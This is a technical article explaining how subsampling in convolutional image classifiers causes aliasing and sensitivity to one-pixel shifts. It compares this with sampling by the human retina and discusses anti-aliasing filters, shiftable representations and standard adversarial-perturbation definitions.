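# Aliasing in the downsampling layers of image classifiers, and the sensitivity to shifts and fine detail it causes

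## Sampling, aliasing and how convolutional networks shrink images

Aliasing is a distortion that occurs when samples of a signal are too far apart to capture its detail. The detail then appears in the samples as a coarser pattern that the signal never contained. For example, a turning wheel can appear to roll backwards on film if the camera takes too few frames per turn.

The same distortion occurs in image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to a category such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Many of them are convolutional neural networks, which process a picture in a series of layers and reduce its resolution several times. They usually don't remove the fine detail that the smaller grid cannot hold, so it reappears as false coarse structure. Researchers have linked this aliasing to two weaknesses. Shifting a picture by a single pixel can change the predicted category, and so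 can adding a faint, fine pattern that a person would not notice. There is strong evidence that aliasing contributes to the sensitivity to shifts, but the evidence is mixed for deliberately crafted patterns. Proposed repairs include blurring before the network discards samples, filtering around its nonlinear steps, choosing which samples to keep based on the image's content, and using a Fourier transform to cut off high frequencies.

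### Feature maps, stride and pooling

A digital photograph is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer computes new grids from these, called feature maps. Each feature map has its own kernel, a small table of weights, often 3 × 3. To compute one entry of the map, the layer lays the kernel over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the kernel one pixel along and repeats. When there are several input grids, the kernel has a 3 × 3 slice for each, and the layer adds the results. Training sets the weights. A kernel with negative weights on the left and positive ones on the right, for instance, gives large values at vertical edges.

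Most networks follow a convolution with a simple nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The next layer takes the resulting feature maps as its input. Because a convolution applies the same kernel at every position, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. This property is called shift equivariance, and *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the open online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, treats it as central to the design. Except near the image borders, it holds as long as the kernel moves one pixel at a time.

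The stride is the step between neighbouring outputs. With a stride of 2, the layer evaluates the kernel only at every second row and column, which halves the height and width of the map. 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 2 shrink the maps throughout ResNet, one of the most widely used families of classifiers.

Pooling layers also shrink maps, but they have no weights to learn. Max pooling slides a window over the map and keeps the largest value in each window, while average pooling keeps the mean. The window is usually 2 × 2 with a stride of 2, so the windows tile the map without overlap. If one position in a window holds a 1 and the other three hold 0, max pooling returns 1 and average pooling returns 0.25. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* explains that the maximum shows whether a feature is present somewhere in the neighbourhood, while the mean shows how much of the neighbourhood it covers.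 Global average pooling takes the mean of each whole map, reducing it to a single number. Modern classifiers typically do this near the end, and a last layer then turns the resulting numbers into a score for each category.

There are two reasons to shrink at all, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Padding, Stride, and Dilation* puts figures on both. One is computation. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, and a network at full resolution would have to compute every feature map at all of them, in every layer. The other is the receptive field, the patch of the original image on which a given entry of a feature map depends. At stride 1, each 3 × 3 layer widens that patch by only two pixels, so a network would need more than 100 layers before any entry depended on the whole picture. Strides multiply the reach of everything that comes after them. The width of the receptive field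 is

r = 1 + Σᵢ (kᵢ − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sᵢ₋₁),

where kᵢ is the kernel width of layer i and the s terms are the strides of the layers before it. Three 3 × 3 layers with stride 1 reach 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. Give the first two layers a stride of 2 and the reach is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. Classifiers for 224-pixel images commonly have five stages with stride 2, after which one step in the feature map spans 32 pixels of the photograph and only 7 × 7 positions are left.

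Each of these layers can be split into two operations: computing a value at every position, then discarding some of those values. A convolution with stride 2 gives the same result as one with stride 1 followed by discarding every second row and column. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, note that software often computes it this way. Max pooling likewise takes a maximum at every position, then discards some of the results. The discarding step, which keeps only every s-th position, is called subsampling. Downsampling means any reduction of resolution, with or without filtering beforehand.

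### Spatial frequency and the folding rule

The harm done by subsampling depends on how quickly the values in the map vary between neighboring positions. Spatial frequency measures this in cycles per pixel. Stripes that repeat every eight pixels have a frequency of 1/8 cycle per pixel. The fastest possible alternation switches between light and dark at every pixel, so it repeats every two pixels and has a frequency of 1/2. Any image is a sum of waves with different frequencies, directions and strengths, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the image contains. Smooth shading contains low frequencies, fine texture contains high ones, and sharp edges contain both.

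The sampling theorem gives the limit. In the form that Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, state it, samples determine a repeating signal uniquely if and only if the signal contains no frequency at or above half the sampling rate. Put differently, every wave needs more than two samples per cycle. Exactly two are not enough, because they might fall on the crest and the trough or might both fall where the wave crosses zero, in which case the samples show nothing at all. Half a cycle per sample is the Nyquist limit. (Smith (2007), in *Mathematics of the Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT), with Audio Applications*, adopts this term because writers have used "Nyquist rate" for two different quantities.)

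Subsampling a feature map by a factor of s places samples s pixels apart, so the limit of half a cycle per sample becomes 1/(2s) cycle per original pixel. A stride of 2 therefore lowers the limit from 1/2 to 1/4 in each direction, and the subsampled map cannot represent three quarters of the original two-dimensional frequency range.

The folding rule gives a wave's frequency after subsampling. In the wave cos(2πfn), f is the frequency in cycles per pixel and n counts pixels. Subsampling by s keeps pixels 0, s, 2s and so on, so the m-th remaining sample, counting from 0, has the value cos(2π · sf · m), and the new frequency is sf cycles per sample. Because m is a whole number, adding a whole number to sf adds only complete turns and leaves the cosine unchanged. Frequency f therefore becomes sf modulo 1 cycle per sample. A result r above 1/2 is equivalent to 1 − r, since a cosine at 3/4 cycle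 per sample takes the same values as one at 1/4.

Now apply this to a wave at 3/8 cycle per pixel and a stride of 2. The rule gives 2 · 3/8 = 3/4, which is the same as 1/4 cycle per sample. The numbers bear it out. Over eight pixels the wave takes the values

1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71,

and every second one of these is 1, 0, −1, 0, a clean wave with a period of four samples. A wave at 1/8 cycle per pixel, three times as coarse, starts 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1 and also leaves 1, 0, −1, 0. After subsampling the two are identical, and no later layer can tell them apart. Sound behaves in the same way. In Smyth (2019), in *Music 171*, an undersampled tone of 3 Hz passes for one of 1 Hz, which is what the rule gives at four samples per second.

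In two dimensions, the rule applies to rows and columns separately. At stride 2, diagonal stripes with a frequency of 1/8 across and 3/8 down become stripes with a frequency of 1/4 across and −1/4 down. The minus sign means they now slant the other way. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba illustrate aliasing with a reversal of this kind.

### The spectrum after subsampling

For a whole signal, rather than one wave at a time, there is an exact formula. Write the subsampled signal as y[n] = x[sn]. Then

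Y(f) = (1/s) · { X(f/s) + X((f − 1)/s) + … + X((f − s + 1)/s) }.

x is the original row of values, y is the row that remains, n is the position in y, and s is the stride. X and Y are the Fourier transforms of x and y. X(f) is the strength and phase of frequency f in x, summed over all of its pixels, and Y(f) is the same for y. In Y(f), f is measured in cycles per remaining sample. Dividing it by s converts it to cycles per original pixel, so X has f/s where Y has f. The factor 1/s appears only because y has fewer values to sum, and a single wave keeps its height. *ECE 417 Lecture 24* (Hasegawa-Johnson, 2017) gives the formula in this form for images, with angles in place of cycles.

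For |f| below 1/2, the term X(f/s) is the legitimate one, the coarse content that belongs at that frequency. All the others are aliases. At a stride of 2 there is one alias per frequency: Y(1/4) is half the sum of X(1/8) and X(−3/8), the very pair that gave identical samples above. (For a row of ordinary real numbers, X(−3/8) has the same strength as X(3/8).)

Smith (2007) proves this in *Downsampling Theorem (Aliasing Theorem)* by adding up the shifted copies of the spectrum. This multiplies each pixel n by a geometric series that equals s when n is a multiple of s and 0 otherwise, so adding the copies does the same thing as dropping the unwanted pixels. For example, at a stride of 2, multiplying a row by the alternating sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, adding the result to the original row and halving the sum keeps the even pixels and sets the odd ones to zero. The multiplication produces the alias,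 which is a copy of the spectrum with every frequency shifted by 1/2.

Aliasing is also irreversible, because it adds parts of the spectrum together. CCRMA's *Alias Operator*, from the same textbook at Stanford's music and acoustics centre, shows this with a spectrum of six numbers. The blocks 0, 1, 2 and 3, 4, 5 are added element by element to give 3, 5, 7, and nobody can recover the original six numbers from those three sums.

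### The alternating pattern

The fastest alternation in a row of a feature map is +e, −e, +e, −e and so on, where e is some small number. Its frequency is 1/2. Subsampling with a stride of 2 doubles the frequency to 1, which is 0 modulo 1, so the result is constant. If the subsampling keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, the result is +e everywhere, but shifting the row by one pixel first makes it −e everywhere. Dive into Deep Learning gives a version with 1, 0, 1, 0, which becomes all ones or all zeros.

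This example shows sensitivity to both shifts and fine detail. Shifting the input by one pixel, a change no viewer would care about, reverses the sign of the whole output. A ripple that averages to zero, and may be too faint and fine to notice, becomes a uniform rise or fall across the map, which later layers cannot distinguish from a real change in the average level. The formula explains both effects. Y(0) combines the true average, X(0), with the alternating component, X(−1/2), and a one-pixel shift flips the sign of X(−1/2) but leaves X(0) unchanged.

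How badly a real layer aliases the ripple depends on what it computes before it discards samples. An edge-detecting kernel that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour doubles the ripple's amplitude, and subsampling then yields a constant −2e or +2e, depending on the shift. Average pooling over pairs cancels the ripple. Max pooling returns +e in both positions, so the shift doesn't change the output in this case, but the fine pattern still becomes a constant.

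### Filtering before subsampling

The textbook remedy is to apply a low-pass filter, which keeps coarse structure and removes fine detail, before subsampling. With its cutoff at the new Nyquist limit of 1/(2s) cycle per pixel, the filter makes the alias terms in the formula zero, so nothing folds. The fine detail is lost with or without the filter, but the filter prevents it from leaving a false pattern.

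Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, pointed out that the common ways of shrinking feature maps ignore the sampling theorem. Average pooling comes closest to following it, since it is equivalent to a weak blur followed by subsampling, but max pooling and strided convolution had largely replaced it by 2019. Zhang proposed blur pooling, which applies a fixed blur directly before subsampling.

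An ideal low-pass filter would leave every frequency below the cutoff untouched and remove everything above it. Hasegawa-Johnson gives its weights. For a stride of 2 they are sin(πn/2)/(πn), with 1/2 at the centre. That makes 0.5 in the middle, then 0.32, 0, −0.11, 0, 0.06 and so on outwards on both sides. The weights shrink only in proportion to 1/n and never stop, so the exact filter needs a kernel of infinite width. Cutting it off has a price. When Hasegawa-Johnson shrank a photograph of a cat by a factor of 4 and enlarged it again, using a filter 127 entries long, faint ripples still showed in the picture. (Tapering the ends of the filter would remove many of them.)

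A kernel of three or five weights is much further from the ideal. The share of each frequency that a symmetric kernel passes is a sum of a few cosines, which is a smooth curve, and such a curve cannot stay at 1 up to a cutoff and then drop straight to 0. Three short kernels that Zhang tested, applied along one direction, pass these shares of a wave's height:

| Kernel | 1/8 cycle per pixel (should stay) | 3/8 cycle per pixel (should go) | 1/2 cycle per pixel (should go) |
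|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal filter, stride 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| (1, 1) / 2 | 92% | 38% | 0% |
| (1, 2, 1) / 4 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) / 16 | 73% | 2% | 0% |

All three kernels remove the alternating pattern. The wave at 3/8 is harder to remove, and the kernels that suppress it best also most weaken the wave at 1/8, which the smaller grid could have represented without aliasing. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba describe this as an essential trade-off between anti-aliasing strength and loss of quality. Lecture slides from the University of Washington name the infinite filter as the theoretical ideal but recommend smoother Gaussian or cubic filters in practice.

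### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, chosen to make a model err. Two limits on its size are standard. An L-infinity limit of ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. An L2 limit of ε caps the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot or many a little. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, Grabinski and colleagues use an L-infinity limit of 8/255, or eight steps on a 0–255 colour scale, and an L2 limit of 0.5, which would allow a change of about 2.3 steps if spread evenly over the image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single-step attack that changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the loss L, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps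 of the same kind, recomputing the direction each time and clipping the result to stay within the limit. Restarting it from random points makes it stronger. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including an adaptive version of PGD, and is widely used as a benchmark because models that withstand one attack often fail against another. Adversarial training, the main defence, trains the model on perturbed inputs. It seeks the weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst permitted perturbation, min over θ of max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ), where y is the correct label. In practice, FGSM or PGD approximates the inner maximum, and Grabinski and colleagues estimate that such methods typically multiply training time by seven to fifteen.

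## What the human eye filters out before it samples

The human eye also samples images on a grid, but it blurs them first. The cornea and lens form an image on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, where separate cells called cones measure the light. Light spreads as it passes through the pupil, and no lens focuses perfectly, so the finest detail in a scene never reaches the cones. For pictures at ordinary viewing sizes, however, this blur explains little of why people miss the patterns that upset networks.

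### Optical blur and cone spacing

Vision researchers measure an image's size by the angle it takes up in the field of view. A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, and a minute of arc is a sixtieth of a degree. They measure spatial frequency in cycles per degree, so moving a picture further away raises every frequency in it.

Cones are densest in the fovea, the small region of the retina at the centre of gaze. Williams (1985), in *Aliasing in Human Foveal Vision*, takes their spacing there to be 3 micrometres, or 0.62 minutes of arc. Because the cones form a hexagonal pattern, their rows are only about 0.54 minutes apart. Two rows per cycle gives a Nyquist limit of 56 cycles per degree. Wang, Bensaid and colleagues (2019), in *Human foveal cone photoreceptor topography and its dependence on eye length*, imaged the cones in 28 living eyes with an instrument that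 corrects for the eye's blur. The peak densities they found correspond to a higher average limit of about 65 cycles per degree, with individual eyes between 59 and 74.

The optical cutoff is close to these figures. In *The Invisible Cone Mosaic*, Williams puts it at 63 cycles per degree for green light and a pupil 2 millimetres wide. Stripes finer than that reach the retina as even grey. Stripes at 56 cycles per degree keep only about a tenth of their contrast (the difference in brightness between light and dark bars, divided by the sum). A wider pupil can let slightly more fine detail through. Like a short blur kernel, the optics also weaken frequencies that the grid could have represented.

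Measurements of human vision are consistent with this. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) moved a monitor on rails towards or away from 18 observers to vary the fineness of a striped pattern smoothly. On average, observers could detect black-and-white stripes up to 94 pixels per degree when looking straight at them, which is 47 cycles per degree at two pixels per cycle. The best individual values were around 60 cycles per degree.

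### Laser fringes that bypass the optics

If blur protects the fovea from aliasing, aliasing should appear when the blur is removed. Williams removed the blur by splitting a red laser beam in two and sending both halves into the eye through tiny points in the pupil. Where the beams overlap on the retina, they interfere and form regular stripes called fringes. Defects in the eye's focus shift the fringes but barely weaken them. Moving the two points farther apart makes the fringes finer, up to about 200 cycles per degree when the points are at the edges of a fully dilated pupil.

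Williams changed the contrast of the stripes without changing the average light, so observers could not guess from the brightness that stripes had appeared. Each beam pulsed 400 times a second, too fast for the eye to notice, and the contrast depended on how far the two beams' pulses overlapped in time. On each trial, an observer saw two half-second intervals and had to pick the one with the stripes. Williams measured four thresholds per frequency, using 50 trials for each. Two of the three observers could still pick the right interval at 200 cycles per degree, and the third did so reliably up to 150. When Williams blocked one beam, leaving the pulses but no stripes, they did no better than chance.

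Eleven people, two of whom knew nothing of the experiment's purpose, described or drew what they saw when the stripes were finer than 60 cycles per degree. They saw patterns other than the stripes themselves. At 80 cycles per degree, they saw a ring of fine wavy lines around the centre of gaze. By about 100, the ring had shrunk to a small patch resembling a fingerprint or zebra stripes. Somewhere between 150 and 160, this pattern abruptly vanished, leaving a faint grain.

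The folding rule explains much of this. Rows of cones 0.54 minutes of arc apart sample the image about 112 times per degree, so a fringe at 110 cycles per degree folds to about 2, a coarse, visible pattern. A fringe at 80 folds to about 32, which is hard to see. Further from the centre the cones are more widely spaced, and at some distance the spacing of their rows matches that of the 80-cycle fringe, which would explain the ring. Williams got similar patterns by laying gratings over the cone positions from a macaque's fovea.

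He also asked three observers to adjust the fringe until the zebra stripes looked coarsest, which should happen when one cycle spans exactly one row of cones. They chose periods of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.57 minutes of arc, close to the 0.54 predicted from anatomy. This agreement is the best evidence that the cones cause the aliasing. If a sparser set of nerve cells further along the visual pathway were responsible, the coarsest pattern could have appeared at a longer period.

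### Aliasing away from the centre of gaze

Outside the fovea, cone spacing widens much faster than optical quality declines, so the eye's blur no longer removes all the detail too fine for the cones to sample, and aliasing can occur without a laser. Williams suggests placing a finely ruled grating on a light table and looking at it from the corner of the eye. Stripes above roughly 15 cycles per degree can turn into shimmering noise when they fall ten degrees from the centre of gaze, in the part of the retina nearer the nose. Observers can tell the grating from plain grey but not which way its stripes run, and *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* (2022) cites evidence that fine vertical gratings can look horizontal in peripheral vision.

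In 1987, Thibos, Cheney and Walsh projected gratings made of laser fringes onto the retina, at up to 35 degrees from the centre of gaze, and distinguished detecting a grating from resolving its stripes. In the fovea, under ordinary viewing, the finest grating people can detect is also the finest they can resolve. In the periphery, they can detect gratings that are too fine to resolve, and they see these as aliases. Ashraf and colleagues include the experiment in their survey of acuity measurements.

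The irregular arrangement of cones outside the fovea may explain the noisy appearance. In papers from 1982 and 1983, Yellott argued that this disorder protects vision. A regular grid turns a fine wave into one particular false wave, while an irregular grid scatters the wave's energy over many frequencies and directions, producing noise that is less conspicuous than a false pattern. Williams doubts that this does much to hide aliasing, because people need about as much contrast to detect it in the disordered periphery as in the regular fovea. He thinks it matters more that natural scenes contain little strong fine detail and that their coarser content can mask weak aliases. A classifier's feature maps lack any such protection from disorder because their grids are perfectly regular.

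### Whether people can see the patterns that networks react to

A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels that spans 10 degrees, about the size of a 10-centimetre print seen from 60 centimetres, has 22.4 pixels per degree. A pattern that alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next repeats every two pixels, so its frequency is 11.2 cycles per degree. This is less than a quarter of the limit that Ashraf and colleagues measured. Diffraction at a 2-millimetre pupil would leave about 77% of the pattern's contrast. The typical observer's limit falls to 11 cycles per degree only around 20 degrees away from the centre of gaze.

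The eye's optics would remove the pattern only if the picture shrank until its 112 cycles reached about 60 per degree, which happens at a width of 1.9 degrees, or 2 centimetres at the same distance. A 32-pixel image from CIFAR-10 would have to be about a quarter of a degree wide. The mismatch is larger deeper in a network. When the photograph spans 10 degrees, the 7 × 7 grid at the end of a typical classifier can represent nothing finer than 0.35 cycles per degree, so a person can plainly see much of the detail that is too fine for the grid.

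Contrast is a better explanation for why people miss a faint pattern. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast an observer can detect. In Williams's laser experiment, it peaked at about 10 cycles per degree, close to the frequency of the alternating pattern in the photograph. The peak was about 50, so stripes needed a contrast of at least 2% to be visible. Typical values are 200 to 300, which correspond to contrasts of 0.3% to 0.5%. Williams traced the difference to speckle, the random grain of laser light, which masked the stripes. When he replaced 90% of the laser light with a steady background of ordinary light, sensitivity returned to the normal range.

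A ripple that raises and lowers pixel values by one step around a mid-grey of 128 has a contrast of 1/128, or 0.8%. By these thresholds, it should be just visible on a plain grey field and invisible under speckle. At eight steps, the usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10, the contrast is 6%, and most screens would roughly double that because their light output is not proportional to pixel value. A regular ripple of that strength ought to be easy to see on a blank wall, but the texture of fur or foliage may hide it.

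People's gaze wanders even when they try to hold it still. Wang and colleagues measured an average standard deviation of 3.94 minutes of arc in gaze position. One pixel of the 10-degree photograph is 2.7 minutes wide, or more than four cone spacings. The image on the retina therefore keeps moving by more than a pixel, yet objects don't seem to change identity as a result.

### Recognising objects in new places

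Researchers have mostly studied much larger displacements. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, stress the distinction between trained and online invariance. With trained invariance, a viewer who has seen many dogs in one part of the visual field can recognise a new dog there. With online invariance, a viewer who learns an object in one place can immediately recognise it in places where they have never seen anything of its kind. Online invariance is much more demanding, and the evidence that humans have it is mixed.

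In *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision* (2020), Han, Roig and colleagues flashed pairs of Korean letters, each letter for 33 milliseconds, to people who could not read them, and asked whether the two letters were the same. The first letter appeared at the centre of gaze and the second to one side. Accuracy for letters half a degree tall dropped significantly when the second letter was only 1 degree away, but for letters 2 degrees tall it stayed high out to 7 degrees. Han and colleagues concluded that human invariance to translation is limited.

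*A case for robust translation tolerance in humans and CNNs* (Blything, Biscione and Bowers, 2020) objected that Han and colleagues had compared displaced letters with letters shown at the centre of gaze. Vision is sharpest there, so poor acuity for the displaced letters could look like a failure to generalise. The fairer comparison is between two letters shown in the same peripheral spot and two shown on opposite sides, equally far from the centre. In Han and colleagues' own data, accuracy in those two conditions was similar, even when the largest letters were 14 degrees apart.

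In a larger set of experiments, described in *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation tolerance*, Blything, Biscione and colleagues (2020) first taught 70 participants to sort 24 unfamiliar three-dimensional shapes into two categories. A mask covered the shape whenever an eye tracker detected that the participant's gaze had strayed. In one experiment, ten people learned the shapes 9 degrees to one side of their gaze and then saw them for a tenth of a second on the other side, a displacement of 18 degrees. They classified 84% correctly; guessing would give 50%.

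Displacement still reduced accuracy somewhat. In another experiment, participants were right 93% of the time at a trained position 9 degrees out and 85% at the untrained position opposite, so weak peripheral vision can't explain the whole loss. A further experiment found no clear difference, 83% against 81%. Because of such losses, Blything and colleagues chose the word "tolerance" over "invariance". Each experiment had only ten participants, and the data exclude another 17 people who didn't complete the training in 90 minutes.

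These experiments offer only indirect evidence about one-pixel shifts. At 22.4 pixels per degree, 18 degrees is about 400 pixels, and nobody tested whether moving a shape by a few minutes of arc changed a participant's answer. A network can do well over large displacements and still be unstable over small ones. Blything and colleagues trained a convolutional network, VGG16, on the same shapes in one position. When the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its accuracy fell only from about 100% to 85% across displacements of up to four object widths, much like that of the participants. Without pretraining, the standard version generalised poorly. Biscione and Bowers found that pretraining on ImageNet helped all seven networks they tested. People also have years of practice at seeing things in different places, so their tolerance to displacement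 isn't simply a product of how the eye samples.

### Eye movements and later pooling

The comparison with the eye supports the claim that a filter matched to the sampling grid prevents aliasing, and that bypassing the filter lets aliasing through. It is weaker evidence of how a network with such a filter would behave, because human vision does not rely on that filter alone.

One is movement. *Sub-cone visual acuity can be achieved with less than 1 arcmin retinal slip* (2026) reports tests with letters shown with their optical blur corrected. When a letter flashed for 3 milliseconds, too short a time for it to move across the retina, participants' acuity matched the Nyquist limit of their own cones. With longer exposures, all but one participant beat the limit. An exposure of 80 milliseconds could be enough, though the image slips by less than a minute of arc in that time, about two cone diameters.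 *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola* (2024) also found acuity beyond the cone limit, with better acuity in eyes that had denser cones. As the image slides over the cones, they sample it at new positions, which can supply detail that a single set of samples misses. A classifier usually receives one still picture and samples it in one fixed alignment. Movement does not eliminate aliasing, however. Williams's observers still saw zebra stripes in half-second exposures, though the stripes shimmered.

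The nervous system also filters signals after the cones have sampled them. In *Color, contrast sensitivity, and the cone mosaic*, Williams, Sekiguchi and Brainard (1993) compared people's sensitivity to laser fringes with the calculated sensitivity of an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the light the cones catch. They showed that neural processing, as well as optics, shapes how sensitivity varies with frequency.

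Filtering after sampling cannot separate an alias from a real pattern of the same frequency, but it can still help by removing both. Williams illustrates this with a proposal by Hirsch and Hylton. Suppose the optics pass frequencies up to 1.5 times the Nyquist limit. Frequencies between 1 and 1.5 times the limit then fold to between 0.5 and 1 times the limit. If nerve cells pool signals from neighbouring cones and so remove everything above half the limit, they remove the aliases along with the real detail in that range. Something similar may happen in the periphery, where acuity falls far short of what the cones could support. A classifier's global average pooling comes too late to remove aliases this way. By then the network has subsampled its maps several times, and earlier aliases may have folded to zero frequency, which averaging preserves.

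## How strided layers make the output depend on position

Strided layers in an image classifier subsample their input on a fixed grid, so the classifier's output can change with how the picture lines up with that grid.

### The dense operation and the subsampling

A layer with stride s computes Subsampleₛ(F(x)), where F is the dense operation, a convolution or maximum computed at stride 1. Away from the borders, F is shift equivariant, but subsampling is not, because it always keeps the same positions. After a one-pixel shift, it keeps values it would otherwise have discarded.

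Zhang demonstrates this on the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 turns it into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row first undergoes a circular shift of one pixel, in which the pixel that leaves one end re-enters at the other, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. With a stride of 1 and the same wrap-around, max pooling turns the original row into 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The shift only moves these eight values one place along, so their sum stays at 6. A stride of 2 keeps every other value, and the shift determines whether those are 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1. The sum of the output therefore goes from 2 to 4, and global average pooling, which is supposed to ignore position, would return 0.5 in one case and 1 in the other.

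The formula for the spectrum after subsampling gives the same numbers. The dense row has a total of 6 and an alternating component of −2, which is the sum of the values at even positions minus the sum of those at odd positions. The subsampled row's total is half the sum of these two numbers, or (6 − 2)/2 = 2. A one-pixel shift flips the sign of the alternating component, so the subsampled total becomes (6 + 2)/2 = 4.

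Strided convolutions have the same problem. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) applies the kernel (1, 0, 1) to a row that is all zeros except for the adjacent values 1, 2. At stride 1, the output contains the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, which moves with the pair. At stride 2, it contains either 1, 1 or 2, 2, depending on whether the pair starts at an even or an odd position.

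### Which shifts are safe

If the input to a layer with stride s shifts by exactly s pixels, the layer outputs the same values as before, moved by one position. Zhang calls this periodic-N shift equivariance, meaning that it holds for shifts that are multiples of N pixels in each direction. One layer with stride 2 gives N = 2. If a second stride-2 layer follows, the shift must also move the first layer's output by an even number of positions, so N doubles to 4. In general, N is the total stride, which is the product of all the strides so far.

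Shifts between the safe ones can produce several different outputs. Mouton and colleagues subsample a row containing 3, 2, 5, 2, 4, 1, 6, 3, 4, 6, 5, 5 by a factor of 4. Depending on the shift, the result is 2, 3, 5; 5, 6, 5; 2, 1, 6; or 3, 4, 4. A feature map has two directions, so a total stride of N allows up to N² versions of the output, and only one shift in N² is safe. With the usual total stride of 32, that is one in 1,024. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) put the total stride of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, which leaves one safe shift in 3,600. A network may happen to give stable answers for many other shifts, but its architecture doesn't guarantee them.

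Zhang measured the loss of equivariance at each layer of VGG13, a network with five blocks of convolutions, each followed by max pooling with stride 2. The inputs were 32 × 32 images from CIFAR-10, and all shifts and convolutions were circular, which ruled out border effects. For every possible shift, Zhang computed the cosine distance between two versions of each feature map, one from shifting the image before the network processed it and one from shifting the map afterwards. This distance is zero when the two versions are proportional to each other.

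The network's features were perfectly equivariant to shifts up to and including the first dense maximum, which is computed at every position. After the first subsampling step, only some shifts preserved equivariance. In a plot of the distance from perfect equivariance for each shift, these appeared as a regular pattern of dots, and the spacing of the dots doubled with each further subsampling step. After the fifth step, the total stride equals the image width of 32 pixels. A circular shift of 32 pixels leaves the image unchanged, so the architecture no longer guarantees equivariance for any shift that moves the image.

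Azulay and Weiss found a similar decline in networks for larger photographs. They trained separate classifiers on the feature maps at different depths, and a one-pixel shift changed the answer more often for deeper maps. The cause could also be depth itself, since deeper maps have passed through more nonlinear steps. Their second experiment isolated subsampling better by comparing two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy, but only the network without subsampling was fully shift invariant, even for pictures placed on a black background at sizes it had never seen in training. Avoiding subsampling takes much more computation for larger pictures. Zhang estimates that removing the strides from VGG while preserving the reach of its kernels would multiply the computation in the second to fifth blocks by 4, 16, 64 and 256, respectively.

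### Shiftable representations

Subsampling can preserve invariance if the map contains no detail too fine for the new grid. Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992), in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, analyzed this for wavelet transforms, which split a signal into frequency bands and subsample each band. When they took a signal whose transform had a single nonzero value and moved it by one sample, its energy spread widely within and across the bands. They noted that strict equivariance is impossible in such a system except for shifts by multiples of the stride, so they defined a weaker property, shiftability.

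A representation is shiftable if the retained samples are enough to calculate the response at every position, including the discarded ones. In the notation of Azulay and Weiss,

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ).

Here r(x) is the dense response at position x, the xᵢ are the retained positions, and B is a fixed interpolation function that weights each retained sample by its distance from x. By the sampling theorem, such a B exists if the dense response has no frequencies at or above the new Nyquist limit, 1/(2s) cycles per pixel.

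Azulay and Weiss prove that global average pooling over a shiftable map is shift invariant. Take the sum of the dense response over all positions and replace each r(x) by its interpolation:

Σₓ r(x) = Σₓ Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K · Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

The second step only changes the order of addition. In the third, K is the sum of B over all positions, which is the same for every xᵢ because moving B along the row doesn't change its total. Shifting the picture only moves the dense response, so the sum on the left stays the same. The sum over the retained samples is the sum on the left divided by K, so it stays the same too. In one dimension, a constant map of n ones adds up to n and its n/s retained samples add up to n/s, so K equals the stride s. The mean of the retained samples therefore equals the mean of the whole dense map.

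Shiftability is more than the sum alone requires. At a stride of 2, only the alternating component folds to zero frequency, so the sum is safe whenever that component is absent. Simoncelli and colleagues proved a stricter result for linear filters: the sum of the squared samples is the same at every shift, for every input, if and only if the representation is shiftable. The stricter condition matters in a classifier because nonlinear layers usually lie between a subsampling step and the final average, and they can turn an alias at any frequency into a change in the mean. (They can also create new fine detail after a properly filtered step, so one shiftable map doesn't guarantee an invariant network.)

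Azulay and Weiss illustrate the proof with a part detector, a feature map that responds to a part such as an eye or a wheel. If the detector gives 1 when the part is exactly at the centre of its receptive field and 0 otherwise, the map always sums to 1 at stride 1. At stride 2, in one dimension, the sum is 1 if the part lies on an even pixel and 0 if it lies on an odd one, so the retained samples miss the part at every second position. A more broadly tuned detector avoids this. If it gives 0.5, 1, 0.5 around the part, the retained samples are either a single 1 or two halves, and the sum is 1 in both cases. But the tuning has to be broad relative to the stride, because at stride 4 the same detector's map would sum to 1, 0.5, 0 or 0.5, depending on the part's position.

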